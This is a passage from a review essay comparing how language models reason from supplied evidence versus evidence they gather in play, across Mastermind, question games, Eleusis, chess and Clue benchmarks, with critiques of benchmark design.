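| Qwen-2.5 distilled (7B) | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.00 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 were about as likely to name the code when they had made the guesses themselves as when Knuth's algorithm had made them. GPT-4o won every game at (2,4) even though it missed a third of its first chances to name a code that the feedback had already determined, so it may have won by trying again.

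The reasoning model, o3-mini, again does worse in play. At (4,6), it named the last remaining code at the first opportunity 78% of the time, compared with 99% when given a prepared record. Poor guesses cannot explain this difference, because the feedback had already determined the code by then. The deduction itself seems to have been harder in play, perhaps because the conversation was longer, colours were repeated or nobody told the model that only one code was left. Given the problems with the perfect-game table, this is suggestive evidence at most.

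### More hints, fewer solutions

Golde and colleagues also sorted the fixed states by the number of hints, meaning guesses with their feedback, that the model had to combine. Models that are strong in general did well with one hint, but their solve rates fell sharply as the number of hints grew, and were close to zero with four hints even for GPT-4o. Only o3-mini solved nearly everything. They conclude that ordinary models struggle to combine several pieces of information, while models trained for reasoning can do it.

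Occasionally misreading a hint would not produce such a steep fall. A model that read each hint correctly 80% of the time, and needed all of them, would still solve about 41% of the records with four hints. The near-zero result suggests that the difficulty is in handling several conditions at once, as Golde and colleagues' conclusion implies.

Records with one hint are a special case, however. In the 16-code game, two white hits is the only answer that settles the code after one guess. If orange-blue scores two white, the code is blue-orange, so the model only has to swap two words and doesn't need to combine hints.

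The number of hints also increases with the size of the game. Records in *mastermind 24 prompt* have one to three hints, those in *mastermind 57 prompt* have three to six, and those in *mastermind 68 prompt*, with six positions and eight colours, have four to seven. If a comparison mixes sizes, records with more hints also tend to have longer codes and more colours. Comparing records with three and four hints within the standard game would better separate the effect of hints from the effect of size.

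### The multiple-choice version

In a third test, Golde and colleagues gave eight open models a finished record and four possible codes, one of them right. They computed the log-likelihood of each code, which measures the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation of the prompt. The code with the highest value counted as the model's answer, so the models didn't have to write anything. Picking at random would score 0.25.

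In one version of the test, the three wrong codes are random. In the other, they are "close", meaning each differs from the right code in only one peg. Neither version uses a code that already appears among the guesses in the prompt.

With random wrong codes, the scores rise as the game gets harder. Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 0.38 at (2,4), 0.52 at (3,5) and 0.72 at (4,6). When it had to write out an answer from fixed states, its scores fell from 0.14 to 0.02 and then 0.01. Golde and colleagues call the increase counterintuitive and suggest that models use statistical regularities from their training to eliminate unlikely codes.

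Repeated colours in the answer options are a simpler cue. In the first 25 items of *mastermind 46 random*, the set for the standard game with random wrong codes, every right answer has four different colours, while most wrong answers repeat one. In 13 of those items, the right answer is the only option without a repeat. The same pattern appears in *mastermind 46*, an early version of the set. Its prompt also gives the number of codes as 4,096 instead of 1,296, apparently from computing 4⁶ instead of 6⁴.

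A player could therefore ignore the record and pick any option that does not repeat a colour. This cue gets stronger in larger games, because a random code is more likely to contain a repeat. Three-quarters of all codes have no repeat at (2,4), but only 48% at (3,5) and 28% at (4,6). The expected score of this player follows from counting codes. The calculation below is not from the paper, and it assumes that the right answer never repeats a colour and that the three wrong codes are different and chosen at random:

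| | (2,4) | (3,5) | (4,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong codes: average of eight models | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Random wrong codes: pick one without a repeat | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Close wrong codes: average of eight models | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Close wrong codes: pick one without a repeat | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The rule matches the average model closely in all six cases. It also accounts for the results at (2,4), where none of the eight models did better when the wrong codes were random, and most did slightly worse. Golde and colleagues overlook this when they write that models consistently do better with random wrong codes, which they explain by saying that similar codes are harder to tell apart. The rule predicts almost no difference at (2,4) and a clear one at (4,6), where changing one peg of a code creates a repeat less often than drawing a whole new code.

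This does not prove that the models used the cue. A few scored above the rule, including Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 0.72 at (4,6) against the rule's 0.66. With tens of thousands of items, sampling error cannot explain that gap, so the model must have used something else as well. Golde and colleagues could test the explanation by scoring the same options after a prompt with the feedback removed. If the scores stayed about the same, the models would not be deducing anything. Without that test, the multiple-choice results are weak evidence of inference, and the rise in scores with code length is no evidence that longer codes make deduction easier.

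The multiple-choice records also differ from the method described in the paper. Knuth's algorithm opens the standard game with two colours, each used twice, but all of the first 25 records in *mastermind 46 random* open with four different colours.

### Newer models

*MastermindEval* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores don't show what current models can do. Later work has used Mastermind mostly to study training, and has tested models only by having them play the game.

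*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used codes of three different digits from 1 to 6, 120 possibilities in all. The model had three rounds of three guesses at the same code and could see the earlier rounds. By the third round, a careful player would nearly always know the code. Qwen3-8B, an open model that can reason in writing before it answers, found it in 27% of third rounds.

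Lin and colleagues then trained the model on five other games, including Wordle and Minesweeper, rewarding it for the number of rounds it won out of three. An early guess that only gathered information could therefore help it earn more reward later. The success rate in the third round of Mastermind rose to 59%, although the model had never practised that game. Training on the same games with a reward for single rounds gave 21%, no better than before training. The increase suggests that the model had learned to use information across rounds, but we can't tell from the test whether it chose more informative guesses or interpreted the feedback better. Lin and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but averaged its results on Mastermind with those on a maze.

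In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on Mastermind itself, with up to twenty turns per game. The model took three attempts at each task, and its average reward on new tasks rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with a standard form of reinforcement learning. These figures cannot be compared with Golde and colleagues' solve rates because the model had more turns per game and several games per task.

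Chatbots have more trouble holding the secret code and scoring guesses than they do guessing. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* describes five games of Bulls and Cows, a relative of Mastermind played with digits, in which ChatGPT's voice assistant was supposed to think of a five-digit number and score a person's guesses. It contradicted itself in all five games, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game it rejected the only number that still fitted all its previous answers.

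The paper attributes this to the design of chat systems, which give the assistant nowhere to store a number that the user cannot see. The assistant therefore has to invent answers that fit some possible number. Staying consistent requires deduction at every turn, because at least one number must still fit all the answers given so far. The paper calculates that a host with no stored number will contradict itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games if it ignores its earlier answers, and in 12% if it takes them into account on 95% of turns. The paper proposes having a program choose and store the number and score the guesses, as in *MastermindEval*.

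None of these three papers tests its models on fixed states, so they leave open whether newer reasoning models also deduce better from a prepared record than in a game they play themselves. The standard game is probably too easy to show a difference, since o3-mini already solved 99% of its fixed states in early 2025. The released records for (5,7) and (6,8) would be a harder test, and a better one if the secret codes in both settings came from the same pool.

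## Choosing what to ask and using the answers

In Mastermind, every guess is both a question about the code and an attempt to name it. In many other games, the player asks questions first and gives an answer at the end, so researchers can check whether a model failed to get the evidence or failed to use it. Zhou and colleagues call it passive reasoning when a model works from evidence it is given, and active reasoning when it has to obtain the evidence itself.

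### AR-Bench

AR-Bench, a benchmark for active reasoning, has three tasks with 100 test puzzles each. In the detective cases, the model questions five suspects to find the murderer, the only one who had all three of a motive, an opportunity and access to the weapon. In the situation puzzles, the model asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange event, such as a letter from a man whose family buried him months ago. In the number-guessing games, the model tries to find a sequence of four different digits, using the same kind of feedback as in Mastermind. The model has 25 rounds in each task before it must answer.

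A program gives the feedback on the numbers, while Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, plays the suspects and answers the yes-or-no questions. For murderers and numbers, the score is the percentage of right answers. For situation puzzles, it is based on how many characters the model's explanation shares with the official one, so a wrong explanation can still earn points.

| | Detective cases | Situation puzzles | Number guessing |
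|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 | 63 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 41 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43 | 55 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 57 | 49 | 1 |
| Students (small sample) | 80 | 67 | 100 |

There are 5,040 possible numbers, so a player who ignored the feedback would find about one in 200. GPT-4o found 35%, which is far better, but a good strategy always finds the number within seven guesses.

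Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at active than at passive reasoning. However, they report no results for the same puzzles with all the evidence supplied, so they are comparing scores on AR-Bench with scores on other benchmarks. In their closest experiment to such a test, they gave five models the record of 25 rounds that one model had played and asked for the answer. Given the number-guessing records of Llama-3.1-70B, four models each found 7 numbers out of 100 and GPT-4o found 8. Given the records of Llama-3.1-405B, the five models each found between 10 and 13.

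The scores are oddly close for such different models. Most likely, the models found the number only when the record already contained it, as a guess with all four digits in place. This fits the 8 and 12 numbers that the two Llama models had found in their own games. In the other records, either the guesses were too repetitive to determine the number or none of the models could work it out. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many records left only one possible number, so the experiment can't separate poor guesses from poor deduction.

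An analysis of GPT-4o's failed number-guessing games suggests that two errors were common. The model misunderstood feedback in 61% of these games, and in 55% it found a correct digit but never worked out where it belonged.

AR-Bench also scores how much of the evidence a model collects. Each detective case and situation puzzle comes with a list of key questions, and another model judges how many of them can be answered from the record. After Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions that had raised this score, it named the right murderer in 62 cases, up from 31. But the share of key questions that could be answered from its record fell from 43% to 35%.

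*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example from MediQ, a benchmark in which a model should question a patient before answering. A 30-billion-parameter model answered 60–70% of cases correctly without asking any questions.

### The same task with the evidence supplied

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Is not Enough*, tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on the same task with and without the evidence. In the first condition, the model sees eight pictures and has up to ten turns of yes-or-no questions to identify the target. In the second, it gets a full description of the target and only has to pick the matching picture. In the third, it gets no information at all.

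With no information, the models scored close to chance, which is one in eight. Their accuracy averaged about 0.54 when they asked questions and was about 0.29 higher when they were given the description. Three good questions are enough to separate eight pictures, so the limit of ten turns does not explain the gap. The larger models scored above 0.9 with the description, so their main weakness was getting the information by asking. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, scored below 0.5 even with the description.

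*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gap. Its benchmark has 474 small games written as programs, each at five levels of difficulty. In the simplest example, the program hides a number from 1 to 4, and the model may ask whether it is odd, whether it is greater than 2, or whether it equals a particular number. The model decides when to stop asking and has one attempt at the final answer. In a separate test, the model received the answers to every question the rules allowed.

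| Model | Solved by asking | Average turns when solved | Solved with all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 6.8 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 7.9 | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45% | 13.6 | 42% |
| Qwen3-max | 44% | 10.1 | 46% |

Claude 4.5 also solved 74% by asking but took 12.9 turns on average, nearly twice as many as Gemini. None of the four models in the table gained more than six points from having all the evidence, and two did slightly worse. So poor questions cannot be the main reason for failure in these games. The comparison may even understate how well Gemini asked, because about half of its failures (316 games) came from breaking the required format.

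Fan and colleagues sort the games by the type of inference they require. In deductive games, the rules and evidence fix the answer. In inductive games, the model must find a hidden rule from examples, and in abductive games it must find the most plausible cause of an outcome. They publish a separate score for each combination of inference and data structure. Weighting those scores by the number of games gives these averages:

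| Model | Deductive | Inductive | Abductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66% | 50% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 66% | 48% | 33% |
| Qwen3-max | 64% | 42% | 35% |

Fan and colleagues attribute the models' better results in deduction to training on mathematics and code, which mostly consists of deriving conclusions from stated premises. In games about sets, however, three of the four models did slightly better at induction. Some failures in inductive and abductive games may also be reasonable answers that the designers did not intend, because more than one answer can fit the evidence.

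Huang and colleagues tested models on logic puzzles and found the opposite of Fan and colleagues. The models answered correctly when given the missing facts, so their failures came from not asking for them. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues gave the models only the facts they needed, whereas Fan and colleagues gave them every available answer, relevant or not. How much models gain from being given evidence, rather than having to ask for it, therefore depends on how much work remains once they have it.

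Huang and colleagues also gave several models the same finished Twenty Questions dialogues. Stronger models named the hidden object more often, which shows a clear difference in how well models use evidence. The number-guessing records in AR-Bench showed no such clear difference.

### Measuring the questions

A more direct way to judge a question is to count the candidates it removes. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) did this in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* for Guess My City, where the target is one of the world's 40 most populous cities. One model asks yes-or-no questions, a second answers them, and a third deletes the cities the answer rules out. The information gain of a turn depends on the answer the model actually got, not on an average over the possible answers. Narrowing 40 cities to one takes 5.32 bits.

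In one version, the model that asks can see the current list of remaining cities at every turn. In the other, it sees only the earlier questions and answers. Each model played 120 games per version, with up to 30 turns in each:

| Model | Won, list hidden | Bits per turn | Won, list visible | Bits per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 93% | 0.42 | 100% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B, without | 10% | 0.14 | 100% | 0.70 |
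| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 94% | 0.41 | 100% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, without | 8% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 81% | 0.35 | 100% | 0.64 |

Written reasoning helped the Qwen models enormously when the list of possible cities was hidden. When the list was visible, the larger Qwen model won every game with or without reasoning, and its questions were nearly as good without it. Much of the benefit of reasoning thus seems to come from keeping track of which cities are still possible. But the visible list also helps by revealing that there are only 40 possible cities. A model without the list may not know this, because the published prompt describes the target only as a city in a geographic knowledge graph.

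Bad questions only partly explain the low figures for bits per turn. Without reasoning and without the list, Qwen3-8B gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits on average, which leaves between one and two cities, but it named the right one in only 8% of games. It had usually collected almost all the evidence it needed, then used up its remaining turns without naming the city, which lowered its average bits per turn. The instructions may have contributed, because they tell the model to avoid questions that reveal the target, although it can win only by naming it.

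Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the reasoning models considered but did not ask. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered about ten questions per turn and chose the best one 19% of the time. Qwen3-30B considered about eight and chose the best one 25% of the time. These rates understate how well the models chose, because the best question was determined in hindsight. With the list visible, the best question that Qwen3-30B considered would have gained 1.40 bits on average, but a yes-or-no question has an expected gain of at most one bit. Some of these questions must have ranked best only because they would have received an unlikely answer.

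Open questions can gain more than one bit of information, but models do not always ask them. In Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues' *GuessingGame* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B had 50 turns to identify a hidden object and could ask anything except what the object was. It identified 39% of the objects, and about 94% of the questions in the games that Hutson and colleagues analysed were yes-or-no questions. When the rules required open questions, it identified 97%. The model had already been free to ask questions such as "What is it made of?", so its lower score came from poor strategy rather than a lack of knowledge or an inability to draw inferences.

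Hutson and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly each answer supported properties such as "metal", and measured how far these ratings shifted the overall distribution. They could not count candidates because the object could be anything. Games in which this measure was one standard deviation higher were 43% shorter. This is a correlation, but the experiment with compulsory open questions gives some reason to think that better questions cause better results.

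### Designing the evidence

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can work out the strategy of a hidden program that plays one of five games, including poker and the grid game BattleSnake. In each of five rounds, the model sees 20 matches between this program and various opponents, then writes its own program to reproduce the hidden program's moves. The model may also write up to five opponents per round and watch how the hidden program responds to them.

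The score is the average difference between the two programs' moves, from 0 for identical moves to 1. Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the initial difference, which is that between the hidden program and a simple starter program. Rahmani and colleagues also ran four of the models with the supplied matches only:

| Model | Supplied matches only | With designed matches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
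| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Designing matches helped DeepSeek noticeably and GPT-5 slightly, but made no real difference to the other two. Rahmani and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the experiments. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake opponent that avoided walls and occupied cells, so that the match would last longer and show the hidden program in more situations. GPT-5.4-mini often wrote an opponent that did nothing.

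Even DeepSeek's improvement may come from having more data rather than from good experimental design, because the designed matches were added to the supplied ones. A fairer test would replace some of the supplied matches with designed ones, or compare adding designed matches with adding the same number of random ones. Each model also ran only once per hidden program, and results in three of the five games vary a lot from run to run.

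### Information that arrives over several turns

Models can score lower when information arrives over several turns, even if they don't have to choose what to ask. Huang and colleagues cite *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville, in which models did worse when they received the full instructions in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. The models did not have to ask for the pieces, so poor questions cannot explain the drop. The same effect may have contributed to o3-mini's lost games in standard Mastermind.

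A long conversation alone does not cause the problem. When Fan and colleagues started a new game in a conversation that already contained a complete one, all four models did as well as before or slightly better. Irrelevant text inside the current game did lower scores, with GPT-5.4 falling from 49% to 43%. A false answer lowered them more, even though the program corrected it on the next turn. GPT-5.4 fell to 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 74% to 58%. Revising a conclusion seems to be harder for models than ignoring an old game. Instructions that arrive in pieces may cause similar trouble if a model settles on an interpretation too early.

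Asking questions over many turns can also help. Huang and colleagues gave models a fixed number of questions to ask, either in a few large batches or over many turns. In puzzles about logic and gene regulation, the models often obtained more of the facts they needed when they spread the questions out, because they could use each answer to choose the next question. In some mathematics problems, however, models that had to ask one question at a time often stopped asking and guessed. Keeping earlier turns also helped in RevengeBench, where GPT-5 closed 72% of the initial difference when it kept its conversation from round to round and 67% when Rahmani and colleagues cleared it.

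### Knowing when to stop

*Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) penalises models that stop gathering evidence too early or too late. It uses the card game Eleusis, in which a secret rule such as "colours must alternate" determines which cards the player may add to a row. The model plays one card per turn, learns whether the rule allows it, and may then guess the rule. Its score is 31 minus the number of turns taken, minus two points for every wrong guess. Twelve entrants, including one model at two reasoning settings, each played 26 rules three times.

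Suppose a model has probability *p* of having found the rule. Guessing now instead of one turn later saves one point if the model is right and loses two if it is wrong. Guessing is therefore worthwhile if *p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or two-thirds. To apply this threshold, the model needs an accurate estimate of *p*.

On every turn, Louapre asked the models for their best rule and their confidence in it. All of them were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. The method exaggerates this somewhat because a round ends as soon as the model guesses correctly. A right rule may therefore count only once, while a wrong rule that a model believes for ten turns counts as ten errors. Most models partly compensated for their overconfidence by rarely guessing unless they reported at least 80% confidence.

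GPT-5.2 was the most cautious. It solved 95% of its rounds and made only 0.28 wrong guesses per round, but after first writing down the right rule, it waited an average of 3.5 turns to guess. It scored about 15 points, compared with 17.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of that waiting may have been justified, since a correct rule still needs testing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 guessed too soon and lost points through frequent wrong guesses. If every rule that a model wrote down had counted as a guess, with no penalty for wrong ones, Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored 20.5, so even the best player lost 3.5 points through its decisions about when to guess.

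In Liu and colleagues' picture game, models often kept asking questions after the answers had ruled out all but one picture. Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores as if the models had stopped there and chosen that picture. The scores, which reward speed as well as accuracy, rose by an average of 52%, with smaller gains for larger models.

To stop at the right time, a model has to identify which evidence it needs. Fan and colleagues tested this by giving models all the evidence in a game and asking which parts they could do without. The models discarded between 62% and 83% of it, including facts they needed. When they then tried to solve the game from what was left, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 71% to 49% and GPT-5.4's from 55% to 38%.

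Huang and colleagues measure a model's decision to stop asking questions separately from its answer. They record whether the facts it obtained allow only one answer, whichever answer it gave. In one of their examples, the player knows that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Finding out whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to tell the four apart. A player who learns only that it has no gills and then says "penguin" may be right, but has stopped too early, because the animal could still be a dolphin or a turtle.

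The models in this study often stopped too early. They nearly always recognised that something was missing, and classed only 0.6% of the incomplete logic puzzles as complete. But they underestimated how much was missing. In puzzles that lacked two facts, their count was too low more than four times as often as it was too high. They were also bad at planning their questions in advance. No model picked exactly the right facts in more than 40% of the puzzles that lacked two, or in more than 20% of those that lacked three.

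A poor first question did little harm if the next one was good. For 12 of 14 models, a good second question brought the chance of ending with enough evidence to within five percentage points of the chance after a good first question. Persistence mattered more in the harder puzzles. Across models, the correlation between the number of turns and having enough evidence rose from 0.19 when one fact was missing to 0.66 in the hardest puzzles.

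Extra turns are of limited use to a model that asks poor questions or misreads the answers. When Zhou and colleagues increased the length of a number-guessing game from 25 rounds to 100, the count of numbers Llama-3.1-70B found rose from 8 out of 100 to 18.

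## Whether solving single positions predicts play in whole games

In chess, both players see the whole board, so neither has to gather information. Apart from a few details, such as whether a king may still castle, the board shows everything a player needs to choose a move. A game is therefore a series of positions that testers could also give a model one at a time, and some of the harnesses described below send each position in a fresh prompt. If scores on single positions predict results in whole games anywhere, they should in chess.

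The two kinds of test still use different positions. In a chess puzzle, one particular sequence of moves wins or gains a clear advantage, and the solver knows that the sequence exists. Most positions in a game have no such sequence, and the player has to choose among several quiet moves. When a winning chance does arise, the player has to notice it without being told.

### Better prompts for puzzles

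In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested whether an improvement on puzzles carries over to play. They took 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, using half to search for better prompts and the other half for testing. The search methods changed only the prompts, not the models, by rewriting a one-line instruction, adding solved examples, or both. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found all of its one to five moves.

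Three models that had clearly improved then played against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. They started from the initial position, with either colour, and from eight common openings. Each game ended after at most ten moves by the model, so the test covers openings rather than whole games. For each move, Lesort and colleagues calculated the regret, or how much worse Stockfish rated the model's move than the best one. They measured it in centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. A queen is worth about 900.

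| Model and prompt | Puzzles solved | Mean regret | Median regret | Checkmated, of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, original | 26% | 56 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, improved | 34% | 53 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, original | 14% | 4,608 | 47 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, improved | 16% | 4,517 | 33 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, original | 8% | 7,094 | 71 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, improved | 10% | 7,030 | 48 | 9 |

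The puzzle scores are averages for the search method that worked best on each model, while the games used one prompt per model. Mean regret hardly changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Lesort and colleagues conclude that solving more puzzles does not by itself show that a model plays better.

Mean regret, however, is a poor measure for the two weaker models, DeepSeek and Qwen. A single move that allows a forced checkmate adds around 100,000 centipawns of regret, as much as thousands of ordinary errors. Eleven such moves among the roughly 240 that DeepSeek made with the original prompt would account for its entire mean. Both models had lower median regret and fewer losses by checkmate with the improved prompts. Together they lost 15 of 60 games by checkmate, compared with 23 of 60 with the original prompts. A difference that large would arise by chance about one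 time in nine, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain.

Any gain was likely to be small, because DeepSeek and Qwen had improved by only about two puzzles in a hundred. Also, many of those improvements were in puzzles that end in a quick checkmate, which Stockfish rarely allows in the first ten moves.

Across models, puzzle scores predicted play. The four models ranked in the same order on both measures, led by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55% of the puzzles with the original prompt and had a mean regret of 18. Puzzles can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, even if raising one model's puzzle score does little to improve its play.

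### Puzzles and ratings in ChessArena

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models play each other and rated them. Only the differences between ratings in the same pool are meaningful. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. The models also tried 1,008 Lichess puzzles and chose a move in 1,000 positions taken from ChessArena games. The last column below shows how often the chosen move was among Stockfish's top three.

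| Player | Puzzles solved | Rating in play | Top-three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | 75% | 2220 | 78% |
| o3 | 56% | 1948 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 1819 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 10% | 1776 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 1686 | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7% | 1654 | 26% |
| Random player | 1% | 1524 | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 1483 | 25% |

Maia-1100, a chess program that imitates human amateurs, won all 44 of its games. The models that solved the most puzzles also have the highest ratings. However, Qwen3-235B solved more puzzles than GPT-4.1 or Claude and chose top-three moves about as often, yet it is rated below a player that picks legal moves at random.

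It struggled partly with the format. In games, 12% of its replies were unreadable or contained an illegal move, even though the prompt listed the legal ones, and 18 of its 45 losses were forfeits. The random player never breaks the rules, and 87 of its 91 wins came from opponents' forfeits. A rating is therefore also weak evidence of puzzle-solving ability, since a player can get a middling one without any skill at chess.

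o3's rating probably also understates its strength, because about half of its replies in games were unreadable and it forfeited six of the 13 games it lost. It solved four times as many puzzles as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its rating is only 129 points higher, which is within the margin of error.

Liu, He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to play chess. They trained it first on discussions of chess, then on moves and written reasoning from ChessArena games, and finally with reinforcement learning in which Stockfish scored its individual moves. Its share of top-three moves rose from 13% to 40%, and its rating rose from 1335 to 1776. The model forfeited no games before or after training, so better formatting does not explain the higher rating. Practice on single moves can evidently improve play in whole games when the gain in move quality is large and the practice positions resemble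 those that arise in games.

### Beating a random player

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) used the random player as the main opponent and ranked 44 models on 30 games each. On every turn, the model starts a new conversation with no record of earlier moves. It can ask for the board or the legal moves, or make a move. The game is a draw if neither side has won after 100 moves each.

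At medium reasoning effort, o3 won all 30 games against a player that chose moves at random. Models without reasoning training won fewer than 1% of their games on average. They lost about 72% by failing to follow the instructions and were checkmated in only 3%. GPT-4o followed the instructions in every game but drew 27 of them because it could not checkmate the random player.

Even a perfect record against a player that moves at random is weak evidence of chess skill. Kolasani and colleagues estimate the random player's rating at −122, while the average chess.com user is rated 611 on the same scale. By the standard rating formula, that user would score 98.5% against the random player. A grandmaster could score at most 1.5 percentage points more, so the test can't be used to distinguish them. At low reasoning effort, o3 won 27 games against the random player and drew three, but its rating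 from games against a chess engine was only 758. It scored 3% against the engine at a level of 1375.

A poor record can also have causes other than weak chess. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73% against the random player. It scored 97% when Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves into the prompt, so that the model no longer had to request them. The opponent and the rules were the same, so much of the model's apparent weakness at chess came from difficulty using the harness. The same change raised Grok 3 Mini's score only from 62% to 72%.

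Ratings here and in ChessArena are on different scales. The random player is rated −122 here and 1524 in ChessArena, where every player started at 1500, so o3's rating of 758 here does not contradict its 1948 in ChessArena.

### Ratings in October 2026

Newer models play much better. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained QUEEN, a small model that combines a language model with a chess network, and compared it with three general-purpose models at high reasoning effort. Each played 32 games against eight engine opponents of known strength. The ratings use the Lichess scale for fast games, on which the median grandmaster is rated 2730.

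Bhaskar and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. The models had to recommend a move and predict how play would continue. A move counts as a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points. The table shows how often the first move, or the whole predicted line, contained no mistakes.

| Model | Rating | First move, puzzles | First move, ordinary positions | Whole line, ordinary positions |
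|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 92% | 97% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82% | 89% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 82% | 87% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 54% | 74% | 47% |

With so few games, each rating has a margin of error of very roughly 170 points, so Gemini may not really be stronger than Sol. Otherwise the order is clear, and it is the same in every column.

QUEEN's first moves from ordinary positions best reflect the size of its lead. About 3% of them are mistakes, compared with 11% of Gemini's, which over a 40-move game would be about one mistake against more than four. QUEEN's rating is almost 500 points higher than Gemini's, but its whole lines are only slightly better. In a game, the model sees the real board again after every reply, so it needs only one good move at a time. Games therefore often don't require the ability to find a whole sequence, which some puzzle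 scores measure.

Puzzle scores can also be misleading when the models were trained differently. An early version of QUEEN avoided mistakes on the first move of 74% of the puzzles, about 20 percentage points more than Luna, but its rating of 1782 was no better than Luna's.

Fixed positions can also test skills other than puzzle solving. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) contains 3,500 fixed questions that range from listing a piece's legal moves to estimating which side is ahead and by how much. The estimation questions leave out positions with a forced checkmate, which makes them closer to the decisions of an ordinary game. Testers could use such questions to identify which abilities a model lacks when it solves puzzles but plays badly.

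### Clue and Minesweeper

In the board game Clue, players must work out which suspect, weapon and room are on three hidden cards. There are 6 × 6 × 9 = 324 combinations. Players ask about one combination at a time, and an opponent who holds one of those cards must show it to the person asking. The other players see that a card was shown but not which one. A good player keeps a table of which cards each player may hold and updates it after every turn.

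*How Clued up are LLMs?* (Ansell and Toney) tested six agents, running on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a text version of Clue. The agents won correctly in only four of 18 games. Under the usual rules a wrong accusation puts a player out, so if all six agents guessed blindly, one would be right in only a few games in a hundred. The four wins therefore suggest that the agents made some use of the evidence, but not nearly enough to solve most cases.

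Ansell and Toney also fine-tuned models on logic puzzles. This did not reliably improve their play, and in some cases the models' reasoning became longer but no more precise. With so few games, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that practice on prepared puzzles will carry over to a game in which the evidence arrives over many turns.

One possible obstacle is keeping track of the evidence. In a later study, *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning*, Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026) gave the agents a table of the remaining possibilities, built from the agents' own reasoning logs. The comparison resembles the one in Guess My City, where models without written reasoning did far better once they could see which cities were left. If agents play Clue well with such a table, their earlier losses came largely from losing track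 of the evidence.

In an older study, *Assessing Logical Puzzle Solving in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and Zhang (2023) similarly found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the basic abilities Minesweeper requires but could not combine them into a chain of deductions long enough to solve it. In Minesweeper, each number on an open square gives the count of mines in the neighbouring squares, and the player has to deduce which closed squares are safe. Both models are long out of date. By 2026, Lin and colleagues had trained Qwen3-8B on games including Minesweeper before testing it on Mastermind.

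### Recognising a strategy and continuing it

Rock-paper-scissors makes it easier to separate understanding a game from playing it, because testers can program the players and know their strategies exactly. Wang and Liu (2025) argue in *Observer, Not Player* that a win rate mixes pattern recognition, planning, modeling of the opponent and luck. In their system, the language model watches two programmed players instead of playing. It identifies the players' strategies and is scored on the chances of a win, draw or loss that its answer implies.

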